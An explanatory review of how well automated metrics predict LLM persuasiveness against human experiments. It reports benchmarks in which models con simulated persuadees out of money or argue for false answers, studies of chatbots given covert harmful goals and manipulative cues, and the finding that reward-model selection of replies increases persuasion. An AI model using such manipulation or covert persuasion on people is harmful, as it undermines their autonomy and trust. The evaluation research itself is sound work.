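| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.5 | 0.54 |
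| GPT-4.1 | 15.4 | 0.54 |
| Grok 4 | 15.8 | 0.49 |

The published standard errors imply that the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of about 1.0 percentage points, or 0.026 points on the scale. All the models share a control group, so its noise cancels when one effect is subtracted from another. By this rough calculation, three of the six pairs differ significantly in the first column and five in the second. After a correction for testing six pairs, only one or two clearly do. GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 swap order between the columns, and these data can't show whether a metric that ranks GPT-4.1 above Grok 4 is wrong.

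The ranking also depends on the models' instructions. In November, GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models when told only to persuade, with an effect of 20.4 percentage points against 17.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When told to use facts and evidence, GPT-5 had the smallest effect, at 11.0 points, while Claude's rose to 20.3. These estimates have standard errors of 3 to 5 points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, because GPT-4.1 also came last with a facts-and-evidence prompt in August. A metric based on a single prompt can at best reproduce the human ranking for that prompt.

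### Nine automated methods on the same fifteen models

Dementaviciute and colleagues compared nine published automated methods that had available code. They gave the methods a common setup, in which GPT-4.1 mini played every simulated persuadee and GPT-4o was the only judge. The fifteen models tested ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in 2026. The researchers ran ten of the models on their own computers and accessed the five most advanced through the developers' APIs.

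| Method | What the evaluated model has to do | Split-half reliability | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rational persuasion* | | | |
| Subjective Opinion | Raise support for a debatable claim | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human text more persuasive | 0.99 | 0.58 |
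| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant persuadee into a harmless request | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| *Manipulation* | | | |
| MakeMeSay | Get the persuadee to say a secret word without noticing | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Con the persuadee out of money | 0.97 | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | 0.98 | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Win two other models over to a wrong answer | 0.74 | not calculated |

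Split-half reliability measures how much a method's results depend on its particular test items. The researchers randomly divided the items in two, scored the models on each half and correlated the two sets of scores, adjusting for the smaller number of items. Eight methods passed the usual threshold of 0.80. Mislead Debate fell short, probably because the setup capped message length, and the researchers left it out of most analyses.

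The eight reliable methods are therefore each consistent, but they don't agree with one another. The mean Spearman correlation between their rankings, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.25. No pair exceeded 0.73, and seven different models came first across all nine methods. Correcting for noise in the scores raised the mean only to 0.29, so testing more items would hardly increase agreement. The differences between methods are mostly systematic, like the biases in translation metrics that averaging failed to remove.

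The limited agreement between methods came mainly from the weaker models, which most methods placed near the bottom. The mean correlation was 0.35 among the ten local models and 0.00 among the five API models. With only five API models, a different set might have given a different figure. Still, developers and regulators most want to know how persuasive the API models are, and which of them looked most persuasive depended on the method.

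The type of task also seemed to matter. Agreement averaged 0.56 among the five rational persuasion methods, but only 0.03 among the three reliable manipulation methods and 0.06 between those three and the rest. With so few methods, this difference could be due to chance. The researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the methods, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of attempts (the corrected p-value for this grouping was 0.39).

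Changing the model behind the simulated persuadee made less difference. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced GPT-4.1 mini, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 for Subjective Opinion and 0.83 for Benign Request. But the persuadee's persona can matter a great deal. In Reduce Meat, the rankings from the easy-to-persuade persona and the hard-to-persuade persona correlated at −0.30.

### A ceiling on average accuracy

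This comparison had no human ranking, so it can't show which method is right. But weak agreement does limit how accurate the methods can be on average, because rankings that differ can't all match the true one. If each ranking is drawn as an arrow, the correlation between two rankings is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Two uncorrelated rankings are at right angles, so the true ranking can correlate with both at no more than 0.71, which happens when it lies midway between them, 45 degrees from each.

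The limit for any number of methods follows in two steps. Let *z*<sub>i</sub> be the ranking by method *i* and *t* the true ranking, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average correlation of *k* methods with the truth is then the covariance between *t* and the methods' average ranking. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and that of *t* is 1, so:

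$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{corr}(z_i,t)=\operatorname{cov}(\bar z,t)\ \le\ \operatorname{sd}(\bar z)=\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}{k}}$$

Here ρ̄ is the mean correlation between pairs of methods. The last step holds because the variance of the average is the sum of *k* variances of 1 and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances with mean ρ̄, divided by *k*².

The eight reliable methods have a mean agreement of 0.25, so the correlation with the true ranking that a developer could expect from one picked at random is at most √((1 + 7 × 0.25)/8), or about 0.59. On the five API models, where mean agreement is zero, this ceiling falls to √(1/8), or about 0.35, and that lower figure applies to a developer ranking frontier models. For the five rational persuasion methods, the ceiling is 0.80.

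These figures are approximate. The 95% interval for mean agreement over all fifteen models runs from 0.00 to 0.50, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.75. The published means also average the correlations on a transformed scale, but the formula is defined for a plain average.

The ceiling applies to the average, so a single method could rank the models very well. But if one method ranked the five API models perfectly, the other seven could average no more than about 0.26, and we couldn't tell from the data which method was the accurate one. The actual average could be far below the ceiling, because the methods reach it only if the true ranking matches their combined ranking. Some of their agreement may also come from a shared bias, since all the methods except Rewrite Text depend on GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-4o.

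The argument also assumes that there is only one true ranking. Arguing for a policy and conning someone out of money may be different skills, with different models at the top. GPT-5's drop from first place to last shows that how models rank when tested on people can change with the instructions alone, on the same topics. If there are several true rankings, MakeMePay and Subjective Opinion could disagree completely and both be right. A developer could then use a good score on either one only as evidence about that kind of task, not about persuasiveness in general.

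### Refusals

One reason for the disagreement is that some models refuse some of the tasks. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that has no effect. When they excluded refusals and empty answers, mean agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.34. A few extreme cases accounted for most of this difference. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and it and GPT-OSS-120B each refused nearly every episode of MakeMePay.

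Models can also decline without saying so. In False Claim, the evaluated model is supposed to write a paragraph supporting a false answer, but GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false answer instead in 64% of cases. Across the fifteen models, the share of paragraphs in which the model declined the task, openly or not, ranged from 12% to 84%. This share largely determined the ranking, and its correlation with the models' scores was −0.81.

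The researchers then scored only the paragraphs that did argue for the false answer. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of these cases, against a median of 63% for all models, and False Claim's mean agreement with the other reliable methods rose from −0.26 to 0.38. The original score had mainly measured how often models argued for the false answer, and the models that did this least often were among the most persuasive when they did. Similarly, Claude Fable 5.1 came first or second on every rational persuasion method except one, but last or second to last on each manipulation method that passed the reliability threshold. A low manipulation score can reflect strong safeguards, so it is a poor guide to what the model could do without them.

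The human rankings contain almost no refusals. Chen and colleagues found that every chatbot complied in August, and that in November Claude once discussed both sides of an issue instead of arguing for one. Those rankings therefore measure how well models persuade when they comply. A metric that also counts refusals could rank the models differently even if it measured persuasive ability perfectly. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to remove refusals from the automated scores or choose tasks that models don't refuse.

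### Metrics checked against people

The table lists checks of automated metrics against human data. They differ in what the researchers asked of people as well as in level.

| Metric | What researchers compared it with | Level of the check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated persuadee in *Persuade Me if You Can* | People's reading of the persuadee's own messages | Single messages, no person persuaded | Kappa of 0.63 |
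| The same simulated persuadee | Belief change in people for three Claude models | Model level | Same order |
| Three LLM judges | Which of two arguments moved people more | Message level | 49% to 55% correct |
| GPT-4o as judge in Rationale | Which of two texts people found more persuasive | Message level, opinions only | 77% agreement |
| Task completion score | Persuasion effects of 24 models | Model level | Predicts effects, but identical for the best models |
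| Fact-checkable claims per conversation | Average opinions under eight prompts | Prompts | Correlation of 0.76 |

The first check tested whether the simulated persuadee's ratings of its own agreement fit what it said. Bozdag and colleagues recruited twelve graduate students to read 125 simulated conversations and judge how far the persuadee agreed with the claim at each point. When the researchers reduced the ratings to agree, disagree or neutral, the students matched the persuadee's own rating 76% of the time. This is good evidence that the ratings fit the persuadee's words, but not that a person would have changed their mind in the same conversation, since the students did not report any change in their own views.

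Bozdag and colleagues compared their ranking of three Claude models with a ranking based on persuasion in people. The human results came from an earlier Anthropic study by Durmus and colleagues, who measured people's agreement with claims before and after they read a written argument. Claude 3 Opus was the most persuasive of the three models, followed by Claude 3 Haiku and then Claude 2. Bozdag and colleagues obtained the same order when the persuading model could make only one argument, and they describe the match as preliminary support. A metric that ranked the three models at random would have a one in six chance of producing this order. The check doesn't cover the longer conversations for which they designed the framework, because they left Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus out as persuaders there to save money.

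The same paper argues that simulated persuadees are more trustworthy than LLM judges. The researchers took pairs of arguments from the Anthropic data and asked three models which argument had been more persuasive. GPT-4o was right 54.6% of the time, GPT-4o mini 51.6% and Llama 3 70B 49.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing. On pairs where people's reactions had differed by more than one point, accuracy was only slightly better, at about 55% for all three. A scorer trained on 10,000 artificial pairs was right 47.2% of the time.

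However, the two methods were tested on different tasks. The judges had to pick the better of two arguments, while the simulated persuadee only had to rank three models, with errors on single arguments averaged out. The judges might also have ranked the models well if their errors had been averaged out, unless those errors favoured particular models. The paper doesn't report how often the simulated persuadee would have picked the better argument in the same pairs. Its results show that judges are poor at the message level and that the simulated persuadee ranked three models correctly, but not that simulation is the better method at either level.

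GPT-4o did much better as the judge in Rationale, agreeing with people on 77% of 211 comparisons. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because people in Rationale only said which text they found more persuasive, and that text may not be the one that changes beliefs.

The check with the most models, 24 of them, used a very simple metric. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4 give each of the 720 messages one point each for being legible, being on topic and arguing for the intended side. These task completion scores predicted how persuasive the models were in people, while length, readability, emotional language and moral language did not reliably do so. Models with an average score of 2 or less out of 3 were estimated to have no persuasive effect, and effects rose steeply between 2.5 and 3.

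Despite this success with real people, the score can't rank frontier models, because Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo already had perfect scores in 2024, and any later model that writes clearly and stays on topic would too. ROUGE has a milder form of this weakness when systems are closely matched. The result with real people also deserves some caution, because the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

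### Counting claims

Information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, can still vary among models that complete the task perfectly. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight prompts, which told it to use strategies such as storytelling, moral appeals or facts and evidence. Across the prompts, the average number of claims had a correlation of 0.76 with participants' average opinion afterwards, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Because there were only eight prompts, the 95% interval for the correlation is very wide, from 0.05 to 0.99.

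This is a correlation between prompts, so it doesn't directly show that the count can rank models. A second analysis comes closer, covering every combination of model, training method, prompt and personalisation in the experiments. Information density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion between these combinations, and 75% among models with their developers' own training. If these are ordinary shares of variance, they correspond to correlations of about 0.66 and 0.87. But both figures mix differences between models with differences between prompts, so a metric could score well by detecting which prompt a chatbot had received.

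Results from Chen and colleagues give reason to doubt that the relationship holds for newer models. They tested the same kind of prompt, which asks for facts and evidence, and an LLM rated the resulting conversations as richer in sources and numbers for every model. The prompt seemed to make Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive, but it made GPT-5 about 9 percentage points less persuasive. If the number of claims rose with the LLM's ratings, a ranking by information density would have placed GPT-5 higher with the prompt that made it least persuasive.

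Hackenburg and colleagues tested 707 issues on British participants, while Chen and colleagues tested two issues on Americans. The studies also used different models, so the cause of the conflict is unclear. Still, a developer comparing new models can't assume that a link found among last year's models holds. Information density is also easy to raise deliberately. A model that learns to produce more claims will score higher whether or not people find them convincing.

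### Do these metrics only measure capability?

Another objection is that automated methods reward models for being generally capable, and would rank them much as any standard test does. To check this, Dementaviciute and colleagues gave all fifteen models a test of knowledge and reasoning and a test of following instructions, then averaged the results into a capability score. Across the nine methods in the table, the correlation with this score ranges from 0.90 for Subjective Opinion to −0.57 for False Claim, where the more capable models refused more often. The ranking from Subjective Opinion, which is adapted from *Persuade Me if You Can*, was closer to the capability ranking than to the ranking from any other persuasion method.

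Removing the influence of capability reduced the mean agreement between the eight reliable methods from 0.25 to 0.15. Some pairs changed much more. The correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to −0.01, so their apparent agreement about persuasion was due to capability. The correlation between False Claim and Reduce Meat instead rose from −0.11 to 0.39.

A metric that tracks capability would still rank models well if capability determined how persuasive they are to people. Among weak models it largely does, because a model that can't stay on topic doesn't persuade people. In the 2024 experiment, the advantage of larger models was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for task completion.

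Among stronger models, other factors matter more than the amount of computation used in initial training. In the 2025 experiments, ten times as much computation added an estimated 1.6 points of persuasion, and a hundred times as much added 3.2. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be equal in scale, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. The difference lies in their post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model responds. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, lists this first among the main findings. In the same study, using a trained scorer to choose the most persuasive replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised it from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

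Scale and capability differ, and the newer GPT-4o may have improved in general ability as well as in persuasion. The Llama result is harder to explain by general ability, because choosing among a model's replies for persuasiveness doesn't teach it mathematics or history. Grok 4 is another counterexample. When it was released in July 2025, xAI reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. But on the five-point scale, it was the least persuasive of the four models that Chen and colleagues tested the following month.

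The objection therefore fairly describes some automated methods, especially Subjective Opinion, but not persuasion in people. A metric that only tracks capability will usually be right to rank a 3-billion-parameter model below a frontier model, but it will miss a model that post-training has made more persuasive without improving its scores on standard tests. The nine-method comparison couldn't show which methods would detect this, because no two of its fifteen models differed only in their post-training. A more direct test would be to run the methods on the two versions of GPT-4o, for which human results already exist.

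## How well automated metrics predict which message or conversation persuades

Automated metrics are poor at predicting whether a single message or conversation will persuade, but it is hard to measure how poor because each conversation yields only one person's change of rating. Some metrics also do well in these tests because the person's replies often reveal whether they have changed their mind, and picking up on this has little to do with recognising persuasive text.

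### Manipulation detectors and the size of belief shifts

Shen and colleagues ran the most direct test with PUPPET, their dataset of 1,035 advice conversations. Participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial. They then talked with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six versions of the chatbot. Four had a hidden aim, either harmful or prosocial, and two had none.

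GPT-4o wrote every reply, so correlations across these conversations are within a single model, although the six versions had different instructions. A replication with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people found shifts of almost the same size but did not retest the metrics.

GPT-4o then scored the full conversations, using prompts from earlier research on detecting manipulation and deception.

| What GPT-4o judged | Correlation with the size of the belief shift |
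|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness, from 1 to 5 | 0.137 |
| Use of any listed persuasion strategy | −0.023 |
| Truthfulness | 0.004 |
| Authenticity | −0.049 |
| Fairness | 0.018 |
| Deception | 0.007 |
| Manipulation (prompt designed for courtrooms) | 0.039 |
| Manipulation (prompt designed for film dialogue) | −0.022 |

With 1,035 conversations, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.03, so only the persuasiveness rating has a correlation clearly different from zero. Shen and colleagues stress that the detectors may still be good at their own task. Manipulative language can fail to persuade anyone, and a chatbot can change people's views a lot without using language that a detector would flag.

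The outcome in this test has its own weakness, because it measures the size of a shift but ignores its direction. If a chatbot argues for a statement, a person who moves from 40 to 60 and one who moves from 60 to 40 both count as a shift of 20, though the chatbot persuaded only the first. Careless use of the slider also counts as a shift. The average absolute shift was 15.7 points, but the published effect size (0.148 standard deviations of 22.4 points) implies an average signed shift of only about 3 points, because movements in opposite directions cancel out. Some of this cancelling is deliberate, since the harmful and prosocial versions presumably pushed in opposite directions on many statements. Even so, because the outcome also counts conversations that backfired, it would understate the accuracy of a metric that perfectly recognised successful persuasion.

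The persuasiveness rating had a correlation of 0.095 with the signed shift. This correlation is also hard to interpret, because a positive shift means more agreement with the statement, and some of the prosocial chatbots were probably trying to reduce agreement.

Even a good message scorer might not achieve a correlation much higher than 0.137. In the earlier invented example, a perfect scorer reached only 0.15 on single conversations from one model. This limit doesn't explain the detectors' results, because the sample is large enough to distinguish 0.15 from zero.

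### Predicting an outcome and predicting an effect

Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to predict each participant's final rating. The predicted shift is that prediction minus the participant's initial rating. The last row below shows how a forecast of "no change" for everyone would perform. That row is calculated from the published averages and is not in the study.

| Predictor | Correlation with actual shift | Average miss, in points | Root-mean-square error | Average over- or underestimate |
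|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | 20.0 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | 21.9 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | 21.3 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | 21.3 | −0.1 |
| "No change" for everyone | none | 15.7 | 22.6 | about −3 |

The correlations are far higher than those of the detectors, but the predictions are not much use for individual conversations. GPT-4o's predictions were off by 14.3 points on average, only 1.4 points better than assuming no change. Llama's and Gemini's were slightly worse than assuming no change. All four models beat that baseline on root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight.

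A correlation of 0.46 is also well above the 0.18 that a perfect message scorer reached in the invented example. The more important reason is that the models in PUPPET had the person's replies and starting belief, which a message scorer lacks. The real data may also vary in different ways from the invented data.

Participants' replies can reveal whether they were persuaded. If a participant writes that they hadn't thought of that and will open an investment account tomorrow, a model can predict a higher rating without a theory of persuasion. The researchers also prompted the models to cite specific moments in the conversation. Predicting ratings from replies could help a company check finished conversations for signs that users have been swayed, but it can't help a campaign choose between two drafts that nobody has read yet.

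The starting belief helps because of regression to the mean. Ratings contain some chance, so people who give an unusually high rating the first time tend to give a lower one the second time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Suppose the initial and final ratings have the same variance σ² and correlate at ρ. The covariance between the initial rating and the change is then ρσ² − σ², and the variance of the change is 2(1 − ρ)σ². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives:

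$$\operatorname{corr}(\text{initial rating},\ \text{change}) = -\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with language models, found a ρ of 0.94 in a control group that did not talk with a model, for which the formula gives −0.17. A predictor that used none of the text and always predicted that high ratings would fall and low ones would rise could thus reach a correlation of 0.17 among people nobody had tried to persuade. If ratings were less stable, with a ρ of 0.7, the same predictor would reach 0.39. Shen and colleagues did not compare the four models with a formula that uses only the initial rating, so it is unclear how much of the 0.46 comes from the conversation.

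These correlations compare predicted changes in ratings with actual changes, which is a better test than comparing predicted and actual final ratings. Correlations between final ratings would have been much higher but almost meaningless. In the control group of *The AI's Poker Face*, using each person's first rating as the prediction for their second would have given a correlation of 0.94.

These results all concern predicting an outcome, which is where a person's rating ends up. A conversation's effect is the difference between that rating and the one the person would have given without the conversation. Suppose one participant goes from 30 to 50 but would have reached 45 anyway after thinking about the question, while another goes from 60 to 70 and would otherwise have stayed at 60. A metric that perfectly predicted the change in rating would score the first conversation higher (20 points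 against 10), but the second had twice the effect (10 points against 5). PUPPET's data can't separate effect from outcome because all its participants talked with a chatbot. A metric that predicts outcomes well may therefore be identifying people who were about to change their minds rather than conversations that changed them.

Accuracy also varied with the chatbot's instructions. GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate, at 0.54, when the chatbot had a harmful aim and used the participant's profile. When it used the profile with a prosocial aim, the four models scored only 0.18 to 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that shifts are easier to predict when the persuasion is more overt. This result is tentative because each version had only about 170 conversations, but if it holds, such predictions would be less useful for detecting subtle influence.

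### Counting manipulative cues

In PUPPET, detectors gave an overall verdict on each conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, instead counted specific manipulative cues and checked whether they were associated with changes in people. It tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements.

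The researchers gave one version of the chatbot a covert goal and told it to use manipulative cues. They also gave a second version a covert goal, but told it not to deceive and didn't instruct it to use the cues. A third group of participants read one-sided information cards instead of talking with a model. An LLM judge then checked for eight cues, including false urgency and appeals to fear and guilt. It checked only the policy conversations because the researchers had validated it only on that subject.

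The judge found cues in 30.3% of responses from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of responses from the other version. Both versions changed people's beliefs about policy more than the cards did, and both made people more willing to sign a petition. Despite the difference in cues, the two versions did not differ significantly on any of these outcomes.

The results for the other subjects were more mixed. In finance, explicit instructions to manipulate led more people to strengthen a belief they already held, but not significantly more to switch sides or invest their bonus. In health, the instructions led more people to switch sides. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates doesn't consistently predict how successful it is.

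The study could have missed a small benefit from manipulation. If participants were spread evenly over the subjects, each version had about 1,100 people per subject, and a difference between two percentages near 50% would have a standard error of about 2 points. A true difference of 3 points could easily go undetected, especially for switching sides, which only people who started out opposed could do. The two versions may also have differed in more than their cues. For example, a chatbot that appeals to fear may offer fewer facts, which could make it less persuasive and offset any benefit from the cues.

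The results for single cues are more confusing. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to end with less change in belief and behaviour, while those in which the model maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings tended to end with more change in belief. The researchers did not correct these correlations for the number they tested, so some may be due to chance.

More importantly, nobody randomised the cues within conversations. The model chose them partly in response to what the person had written, so it may have used more of them on resistant people. In the following invented example, an appeal to guilt always adds 2 points to the shift, but the model uses it mostly on people who are hard to persuade.

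| Participants | Share of conversations with an appeal to guilt | Shift without it | Shift with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive | 20% | 10 | 12 |
| Resistant | 60% | 2 | 4 |

If the two groups are equally large, three quarters of the conversations with an appeal to guilt involve resistant people, and the average shift in those conversations is 6 points. A third of the conversations without such an appeal involve resistant people, and the average shift is 7.3 points. A metric built on this correlation would treat guilt as a sign of weak persuasion, even though appeals to guilt help with both groups. The positive correlations could be misleading in the same way.

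The same study suggests that the number of cues depends on the other party. The judge found more cues from both versions of the chatbot when simulated participants replaced people. The researchers think this is because simulated participants behave differently from real ones. A developer who counts cues in simulated conversations may therefore overestimate how many the chatbot would use with people, and may also draw the wrong conclusion about persuasion.

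Akbulut and colleagues still think cues are worth counting, because they consider an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning harmful even if it fails. A cue count can reasonably measure that harm without measuring persuasiveness.

### Which reply changed the poster's mind

Judging a written reply before anyone has answered it removes the clues that helped the models in PUPPET. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters award a delta to replies that change their view. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta, so differences in topic or in how open-minded the poster was could not explain which reply won.

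Eight language models played the original poster and judged separately whether each reply would change their view. They agreed only slightly with the real posters, with kappa ranging from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The models made different kinds of errors. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the replies that had earned a delta, but also 75% of those that hadn't. GLM-4.7 accepted only 38% and 27%, respectively. When the researchers asked the models to judge as outside observers instead, all eight became more resistant. Gemini then rejected most replies of both kinds, and its total error rate barely changed, from 46% to 47%. The instructions changed how easily a model seemed to be persuaded, but not how well it distinguished persuasive replies from unpersuasive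 ones.

Models and posters agreed on some features of a persuasive reply, such as length and links to sources. But posters were more often persuaded by replies that added new content, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also agreed with one another more than with people, so a vote among them would leave much of the error uncorrected.

The delta is an imperfect record of persuasion. Some replies without a delta may have convinced the poster later in the discussion, and a delta can mean a small concession or a complete change of mind. These errors in the labels lower the best score any judge could reach, though the study can't show by how much.

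*Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for persuasive dialogue, reports better results, possibly because its LLM judge had access to people's reactions. In human debates with delta labels, the judge was highly accurate at giving successful responses higher "effect" scores. The benchmark did not compute this score for a set of counselling answers because the set lacked the patients' reactions, which suggests that the judge was given people's reactions in the debates. If so, its success is another case of outcome prediction and does not contradict the results above. Models can often identify a successful argument from a person's reaction, but they are only slightly better than chance when given the argument alone.

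### What Anthropic's data could show

Researchers have tried to predict persuasiveness from the argument alone since at least 2024, when Anthropic published the data from Durmus and colleagues' study. The dataset has 1,313 arguments about 75 political claims, with seven-point ratings from three readers of each argument. Durmus and colleagues reported that language models' scores did not correlate well with people's responses. The best LLM judge in Bozdag and colleagues' study was right on only 54.6% of pairs.

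An early re-analysis of the data compared pairs of readers who had given the claim the same initial rating and then read the same argument. The changes in their ratings correlated at only about 0.2. Three GPT models, asked to forecast a reader's change without any training, came fairly close to that correlation. They predicted the exact change 43% to 53% of the time, but always predicting "no change" would have been right about 65% of the time.

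So some of the judges' apparent failure comes from the data. If a single reader's response has a reliability of 0.2, the average of three readers has a reliability of 0.43, and a perfect message scorer would correlate with that average at √0.43, or about 0.65. A correlation *r* can be converted into the share of pairs in which a scorer picks the apparent winner, if both sets of values follow a normal distribution:

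$$\text{share correct} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

An *r* of 0.65 corresponds to ordering about 73% of pairs correctly. Even a perfect scorer would therefore appear to get more than a quarter of the pairs wrong, because the argument that persuaded three particular readers more is often not the one that would persuade a large audience more.

By the same calculation, 54.6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 with the arguments' true effects, which is poor but better than the raw figure suggests. The judges' true correlation is probably higher, because the readers in each pair also shared a starting point. Two people who both start at 7 can't go any higher, whatever they read, and this makes the data look more reliable than they are.

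### Asking people which message is persuasive

Advertisers and health campaigns had this problem long before language models. They often pretest messages by asking members of the target audience how persuasive they find each one, because that is cheaper than measuring changes in attitude. Researchers call this measure perceived message effectiveness. Many automated metrics approximate it, because their developers train or check them against people's opinions about texts.

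*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitudes after correcting for measurement error. But O'Keefe (2019), in *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures*, argues that correlations between individuals' ratings and their attitudes are irrelevant to choosing between messages.

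A correlation between ratings and agreement among readers of the same message doesn't show that higher-rated messages persuade more. Suppose the people who find leaflet P most persuasive also agree with it most, and the same holds for leaflet Q. This could simply be because people are impressed by views they already hold. Only a correlation across messages, between average ratings and average effects, can show whether leaflets with higher ratings tend to produce more agreement. *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale*, which presents a newer scale for rating messages' perceived effectiveness, acknowledges that researchers still disagree about whether such ratings identify effective messages.

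O'Keefe has also studied pretests that measure people's attitudes or intentions after they read a message, and these do much better than ratings that skip this measurement. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* describes his meta-analysis of 317 studies that each compared two messages. In 82% of the available comparisons, the message that did better on attitudes also did better on behaviour. For intentions, the figure was 94%. The paper estimates that these shares imply correlations of at least 0.85 between messages' effects on attitudes or intentions and their effects on behaviour. So a survey experiment that measures attitudes can usually pick the message that works better in practice.

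The same doubt applies to GPT-4o's 77% agreement with people in the Rationale test, and such checks are rare. According to Dementaviciute and colleagues, Rationale was the only one of their judge-based methods with any released human verdicts. They also note that the human judgments behind the Rewrite Text scorer depended partly on length, which a scorer can pick up without learning anything about persuasion. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel warn that perceived effectiveness may overstate how well messages persuade.

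People also disagree about single texts. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) asked crowdworkers which of two debaters was more persuasive. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of their agreement, was 0.188, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, but the overall ranking of the 22 debaters was stable.

Differences in persuasiveness between kinds of message also tend to be small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed meta-analyses of message design choices. The typical average effect was a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation between the two versions of a message. The effects to expect in a new study ranged from negative to positive, so either version could prove more persuasive. A metric that rewards a particular style will therefore be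 wrong about many messages even if it is right on average.

### A scorer that did pick more persuasive replies

The best evidence that a metric can predict which messages persuade comes from a test of a reward model based on GPT-4o, which Hackenburg and colleagues trained on belief outcomes. They used it to choose a chatbot's replies. At each turn, the model rated 12 or 20 candidate replies, given the conversation so far.

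This test avoids most of the problems in the studies above. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that did or didn't use the reward model, so they could compare effects on people and not just outcomes. All the candidate replies at a given turn also follow the same earlier messages from the same person, so any difference in their reward model scores must come from the replies themselves.

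The selected replies persuaded people more. With open-source models, the reward model added about 2.3 points to the persuasion effect. With models that had their developers' own training, the gain averaged about 0.6 points, and was close to zero in one experiment and 0.8 points in the other. The reward model therefore predicts to some extent which messages persuade, at least on British political issues.

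A metric does not have to be very accurate to be useful for this purpose. If a scorer's correlation with the true effects of candidate messages is *r*, and those effects have a standard deviation of σ, then choosing the best of 12 gives an average gain of about 1.63*r*σ. With a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the earlier example, a correlation of only 0.3 yields 1.5 points. That scorer would pick the better of two messages just 60% of the time. (Its correlation can't be worked out from the experiment in this way, because the reward model chose a reply at every turn and the gains may have built up.)

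The smaller gain with developer-trained models is hard to interpret because either a smaller σ or a smaller *r* in the formula would produce it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which would leave less to choose from and so reduce σ. But the reward model may also be worse at judging their replies, which would reduce *r*.

Additional factual claims seem to explain only a small part of the reward model's effect. With the open-source models, it added only 1.15 claims per conversation. The researchers estimated from their prompts that each claim adds 0.3 points, so the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3-point gain. That estimate may not apply to claims added by the reward model rather than by prompting.

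In the same experiments, the researchers also trained open-source models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, but this produced no significant gain. One possible reason is that a conversation can look persuasive because the person was easy to persuade. If differences between people account for most of the variation in outcomes, the most successful conversations contain many receptive people and only slightly better arguments. The reward model also learned from outcomes, but its training data included failures as well as successes, and it could use the earlier conversation to judge how receptive each person was.

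## Predicting which person will be persuaded

Predicting which people a message will persuade is harder than predicting which message works, because nobody can observe what the same person would have thought without the message.

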